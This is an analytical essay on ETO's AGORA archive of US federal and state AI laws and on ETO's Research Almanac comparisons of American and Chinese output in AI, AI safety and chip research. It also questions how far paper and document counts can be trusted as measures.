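In July 2025, ETO published a two-part analysis of AI legislation in Congress. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) covers 147 documents from laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defense authorization acts and 36 from 19 other laws, some of them mostly about subjects like energy conservation or airports.

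The analysis begins with a claim that Congress, contrary to conventional wisdom, has enacted many AI-related laws and provisions. The 147 documents come from only about two dozen laws, because many are provisions of the defense authorization act, which Congress passes once a year.

Most of the documents order studies or evaluations, support research and training, bring people together, or call for further rules and guidelines. Very few set performance requirements for AI systems. Pilot programs and new institutions are also uncommon, though one section created an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency. The most common risk tags are security, reliability and safety. About twice as many documents address risks as address harms, and more documents propose support or coordination than address either one.

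Narayanan and Rathinam suggest that Congress may care more about using AI than about its downsides. The sample makes it hard to tell whether they are right. A defense authorization act always orders many studies and reports, whatever the subject, so the pattern may reflect the kind of law Congress manages to pass each year more than its views on AI. The evidence is better for their narrower finding that Congress had placed few concrete demands on AI systems by early 2025.

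ETO has since turned to the states, where most American AI policy is made. Its *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA*, from April 2026, discusses five Utah laws. The first, from 2024, set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and lets companies test AI systems under negotiated limits. It also makes clear that a company can't escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI. Two amendments in 2025 extended the program to July 2027 and clarified when businesses must disclose that they use AI. In many ordinary interactions, they now must do so only if a customer clearly asks. The other two laws, also from 2025, cover mental health chatbots and AI-generated impersonations. Disclosure and the development of further rules are the most common strategies.

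Other states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, three had done so by October 2026: California, New York and Illinois. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found that the strictest proposals had failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did had become law.

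### Why counting documents doesn't measure strictness

AGORA includes failed bills, which is one reason its document count is a poor measure of how strictly a government regulates AI. A state that rejected ten strict bills could have more documents in the archive than a state that passed one. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classed the overwhelming majority of the archive as "hard law", meaning legally binding obligations, but only 43 percent of these documents have been enacted. Another 46 percent are defunct, and the rest are proposals.

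Even among enacted laws, every document counts equally, whatever it does. One section of the defense act for 2021 lets the government fund classes for high school cadets in a dozen subjects, including AI. That section counts as one document, and so does Utah's entire 2024 act. Documents that loosen rules also add to the count. Utah's two amendments raised the state's count by two, although one effect was to let businesses disclose less about their use of AI.

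Counting tags helps only a little in judging how strict a government's AI laws are. Utah's law on impersonations restricts what people may do with AI, yet it had no tag for a governance strategy when ETO wrote about it. The most useful tags would be those for incentives, since they cover penalties, but so few of the 147 documents from Congress had one that ETO left those tags out of its analysis. A law's text also doesn't show whether anyone enforces it. To compare how strict two governments are, a researcher would have to read the laws in force, including the older ones outside AGORA, and find out what happens to companies that break them.

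## What the data show about American and Chinese AI research

Chinese organizations publish far more AI papers than American ones and now also produce more highly cited papers, though the average American paper still gets more citations. The newest figures, in ETO's *Research Almanac*, cover English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. CSET's data team last updated the almanac on August 11, 2026.

For those six years, ETO counts 459,932 AI papers with at least one author at a Chinese organization, 25 percent of the world total. The United States has 261,681 (14 percent), and India is third with 186,797 (10 percent). ETO also counts highly cited papers, the tenth of each year's papers with the most citations. China has 59,577 of these (33 percent) and the United States has 43,026 (24 percent).

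China leads in highly cited papers because it publishes more. About 16 percent of American papers rank in the top tenth by citations, compared with 13 percent of Chinese papers, and American papers average 33.9 citations versus 22.3 for Chinese papers.

Nine of the ten organizations with the most AI papers are Chinese, and the other is France's national research center. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is first with 25,877 papers, though it is a network of institutes and much larger than a university. Tsinghua University is second with 14,290. The academy and Tsinghua also lead in the number of highly cited papers, but the top ten by that measure includes Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard. Stanford's highly cited papers average 219 citations, compared with 127 for the academy's.

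The Country Activity Tracker's figures also stop at 2024, as republished in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026).

China also leads in both the number of AI papers and citations in Digital Science's Dimensions database, according to the company's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025). Digital Science counted only 60,000 AI papers worldwide in 2024, while ETO's shares imply about 1.8 million over six years, or roughly 300,000 a year. China's lead therefore doesn't depend on ETO's broad definition of an AI paper.

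### How China passed the United States in highly cited papers

In 2024, the United States was still ahead on this measure. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, found that 36 percent of highly cited AI papers had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors. China already led in total output, with 25 percent of papers compared with 18 percent for the United States.

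China's share of highly cited papers has risen by only two percentage points since then, while the American share has fallen by 12. China's share of all papers hasn't changed. China took the lead mainly because the American share shrank as other countries, especially India, published more.

Part of that fall may come from the October 2025 data revision, which corrected many authors' affiliations. The growth rates in the current data are better evidence because ETO calculated them all by the same method. Chinese output rose 119 percent between 2019 and 2024, and American output rose 35 percent, so the ratio of Chinese to American papers rose by about 60 percent. The 2024 counts are probably incomplete, but that would explain the difference in growth only if far more American than Chinese papers were missing.

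The trend also predates ETO. CSET found in an earlier brief that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences grew from 13 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2019. The American share fell only from 55 to 51 percent, so the United States was still well ahead at these conferences.

The same brief found that American papers led in citations from abroad. ETO's measure doesn't separate foreign citations from domestic ones. Researchers often cite colleagues in their own country, and China has more researchers publishing, so its share of highly cited papers may overstate its influence elsewhere. The two countries' results also overlap, with jointly written papers making up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019.

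### Where each country is strong

The overall figures hide large differences between fields. The table gives each country's share of English-language papers from 2019 to 2024.

| Field | China, all papers | U.S., all papers | China, highly cited | U.S., highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI | 25% | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Computer vision | 35% | 11% | 44% | 20% |
| Robotics | 26% | 15% | 34% | 25% |
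| Autonomy | 19% | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Natural language processing | 18% | 15% | 20% | 26% |
| AI safety | 12% | 21% | 16% | 30% |

China's lead is largest in computer vision, the analysis of images and video, where ETO counts 201,008 Chinese papers and 62,601 American ones. The field makes up nearly a third of all AI research and accounts for about 70 percent of the gap between the two countries' totals. Outside computer vision, China has 1.3 AI papers for every American one, compared with 1.8 across all AI research.

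ETO's figures for robotics look much like those for AI as a whole. In autonomy, which includes self-driving cars and systems of several cooperating agents, China and the United States are almost even. But ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that Chinese output in autonomy grew 268 percent from 2019 to 2024, while American output grew 28 percent. According to the same post, the United States has a larger share than China of papers that apply AI to medicine, 21 percent to 15 percent. These medical papers are about a tenth of all AI research.

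China has slightly more papers than the United States in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, but the United States leads clearly in highly cited ones. Microsoft is first in ETO's ranking with 516 highly cited papers, and Tsinghua is second with 417.

The figures for large language models are harder to interpret. ETO counts 37,377 Chinese papers on them (29 percent) and 19,925 American ones (15 percent), though the American papers average 80 citations and the Chinese 37. China has more papers on language models than in all of natural language processing (34,592), the field where most of them would be expected to belong. ETO assigns the two labels by different methods, which evidently produce inconsistent results for many papers. China's nearly two-to-one lead in language model research is therefore less certain than its lead in computer vision.

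### AI safety research

The clearest American lead in the Almanac is in AI safety, a small field. In April 2025, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers had published about 45,000 safety papers between 2018 and 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. American organizations had authors on 30 percent of them and Chinese organizations on 12 percent. Among highly cited safety papers, the shares were 44 and 18 percent.

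These figures are estimates based on ETO's deliberately broad definition of AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported in 2024 that some people in the field object to extending the term beyond existential risks, while others welcome it.

The United States still leads in AI safety papers in the newest figures, which cover 2019 to 2024. ETO counts 11,829 American papers and 6,772 Chinese ones. Judging by ETO's percentages, the world total is about 56,000, or 3 percent of AI research. Carnegie Mellon University has the most papers, followed by Tsinghua. Tsinghua has the largest number of highly cited ones, 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126, but Carnegie Mellon's average more than twice as many citations.

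The American share has fallen steeply since ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave the first estimates in 2024:

| Years covered | U.S., all safety papers | China, all safety papers | U.S., highly cited | China, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

This change is too fast to be entirely real, because each period shares five of its six years with the one before. Between the first two estimates, the world total rose by about 15,000 papers and the American total by only about 1,500. The newest American count is lower than the one before it, although American safety research was growing. Changes in ETO's data probably explain much of the fall.

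The American lead in AI safety research has narrowed. In ETO's current data, the number of Chinese safety papers grew 365 percent from 2019 to 2024, while the number of American papers grew 66 percent. If both grew at a steady rate, the United States published about 2,500 safety papers in 2024 and China about 2,100. At those rates, China would have moved ahead in 2025, but ETO does not yet have figures to confirm this.

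ETO's finding that safety is a small share of AI research also needs an update. In a 2026 classification of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 8.3 percent of the papers accepted that year were about safety, though NeurIPS had not yet taken place. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract. The share is about four times ETO's 2 percent, even though the classification used a narrower definition of safety, with fairness, truthfulness and reliability in other categories.

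Most of the difference comes from the years covered. At these conferences, the safety share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 4.2 percent in 2024, then roughly doubled by 2026. For 2019 to 2024 together, it was 1.9 percent, or 585 of 31,566 papers. That is below ETO's 3 percent for the same years, as expected, since the conference count uses a narrower definition.

The two counts also cover different sets of papers. ETO includes every kind of AI paper, and much of the applied work, such as crop monitoring and medical imaging, has little to do with safety. The conferences are selective and concentrate on the methods behind AI systems, so they may show a change in researchers' interests sooner. ETO's 2 percent is a fair estimate for AI research as a whole up to 2023, but it poorly describes what leading conferences accept now. The conference figures aren't broken down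 by country, so they can't confirm or refute the American lead.

### Chip research

ETO's most widely reported comparison was of research on computer chip design and fabrication. *The state of global chip research*, published in March 2025, covered about 475,000 papers from 2018 to 2023. Chinese organizations had authors on 34 percent of them and American organizations on 15 percent. Among highly cited papers, China's share was 50 percent and America's was 22 percent. Nine of the ten most prolific institutions were Chinese.

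The Vivekananda International Foundation's *Global Trends on Chip Design and Fabrication-Related Research* records the country totals behind these percentages as 160,852 Chinese papers and 71,688 American ones. Chinese output grew 41 percent over the period, while American output fell 17 percent.

*Nature* covered the findings on March 3, 2025, with comments from Arnold and his CSET colleague Jacob Feldgoise, according to CSET's *China research on next-generation computer chips is double the US output* (2025). Arnold wasn't sure he had seen so large a difference in any other field. VnExpress' *China outpaces US in next-gen chip research dominance* reports that he found it hard to imagine that so much activity would not eventually affect what China can manufacture. Feldgoise pointed to the next-generation technologies that China is exploring. Asia Times reported that if Chinese companies commercialize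 them, US export controls might no longer protect the country's advantage.

Neither man said China was already ahead in making chips. Semafor's *China catching up to US on chip science, report finds* quotes a remark from *Nature* that the research was "showing us where things are headed". Chen Yunji, a co-founder of the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, told the journal that China lagged in its ability to make high-end chips.

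The Almanac's current page no longer shows China ahead in highly cited chip papers. For 2019 to 2024, the two countries each have 18 percent of them, with the United States ahead by 40 papers. China still leads in total chip papers, where ETO counts 20,786 Chinese papers (22 percent) and 12,187 American ones (13 percent).

These percentages imply a world total of about 95,000 papers, a fifth of the earlier figure, although the two periods have five years in common. Removing Web of Science took out too little data to be the main cause of the drop. The average Chinese chip paper now has 2.5 citations, down from 14.8. Output also appears to have fallen in all ten leading countries, by more than half in the United States. ETO must now be applying the chip label to a very different set of papers, but it doesn't mention this in its post on the 2026 update.

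The older count, about 80,000 papers a year, is probably better because, unlike the new count, it fits the 1.2 million chip papers since 2010 that CSET reported when it checked the label by hand. Both counts show China ahead in volume, by 2.2 to 1 in the old data and 1.7 to 1 in the new. Only the old data show it ahead in highly cited papers, so anyone who cites the 50 percent figure should give its date. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* advises treating the findings of any single analysis as limited and open to revision.

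Both ratios probably understate China's lead, because ETO gives each country full credit for a joint paper. CSET does this because it can't see how much each coauthor contributed. NCSES's *International Collaboration in Semiconductor Research* (2026), from the U.S. government's center for science statistics, found that 53 percent of American semiconductor papers in 2024 had foreign coauthors, compared with 17 percent of Chinese ones. If each country got half credit for joint papers, China's lead would grow to about 2.8 to 1 in the old data and 2.1 to 1 in the new.

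### What the counts leave out

The most obvious gap in the data is papers published only in Chinese, and their absence makes China's output look smaller than it is. CSET's corpus once partly filled this gap by including China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a large database of Chinese-language publications, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* compared trends in AI papers with and without it. CSET now warns in its posts that Chinese organizations' counts would probably be higher if they included work in Chinese, without estimating by how much.

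The comparison of methods by Schoeberl and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many papers are missing, because the corpus still had Chinese-language data at the time. Their classifier put China's lead at 2.7 to 1, compared with 1.8 to 1 today. One would expect their ratio to be lower, because their period began in 2010, when China's output was smaller relative to America's. Other sources and many affiliations have also changed, so a precise estimate isn't possible, but the missing papers could easily number in the hundreds of thousands.

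The effect on highly cited papers is probably smaller, since work in Chinese has fewer readers abroad. Some effect remains, because the corpus also lacks citations from Chinese-language journals to Chinese papers in English.

Unpublished company research is a larger problem for judging the United States. Six of the ten companies with the most AI papers are American, led by Microsoft with 4,641, but the ranking is a poor guide to who builds advanced AI. It omits OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while State Grid, China's main electric utility, is seventh. Chinese companies and the Chinese military also keep research private, so the direction of the bias isn't certain, but the data most likely understate American work because more of the leading AI companies are American. The data probably understate American safety research too, because these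 companies do some of it internally and never publish it.

ETO responds to this gap mainly with caveats. In its chip analysis, it cautioned that much of the work in that field happens inside companies and that papers show only part of it. The tracker's data on patents and private investment help a little, but they don't include unpublished training methods.

Even a complete count of papers wouldn't measure the strength of a country's AI models, which depends heavily on computing power, engineering and money. A count also gives a minor application the same weight as a breakthrough. The strongest models still come from American companies, so China's lead in papers makes it look stronger in AI models than it is. ETO describes its measures of research, patents and investment as meaningful but not exhaustive, in a note that Our World in Data reproduces beside the figures.

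Papers are better evidence of the people and institutions that a country can draw on later. Arnold made this point about chips, and it is plausible for AI too, because universities train the researchers whom companies hire. But some of those researchers move abroad, so a Chinese paper from 2021 may be the work of someone who now builds models in California.
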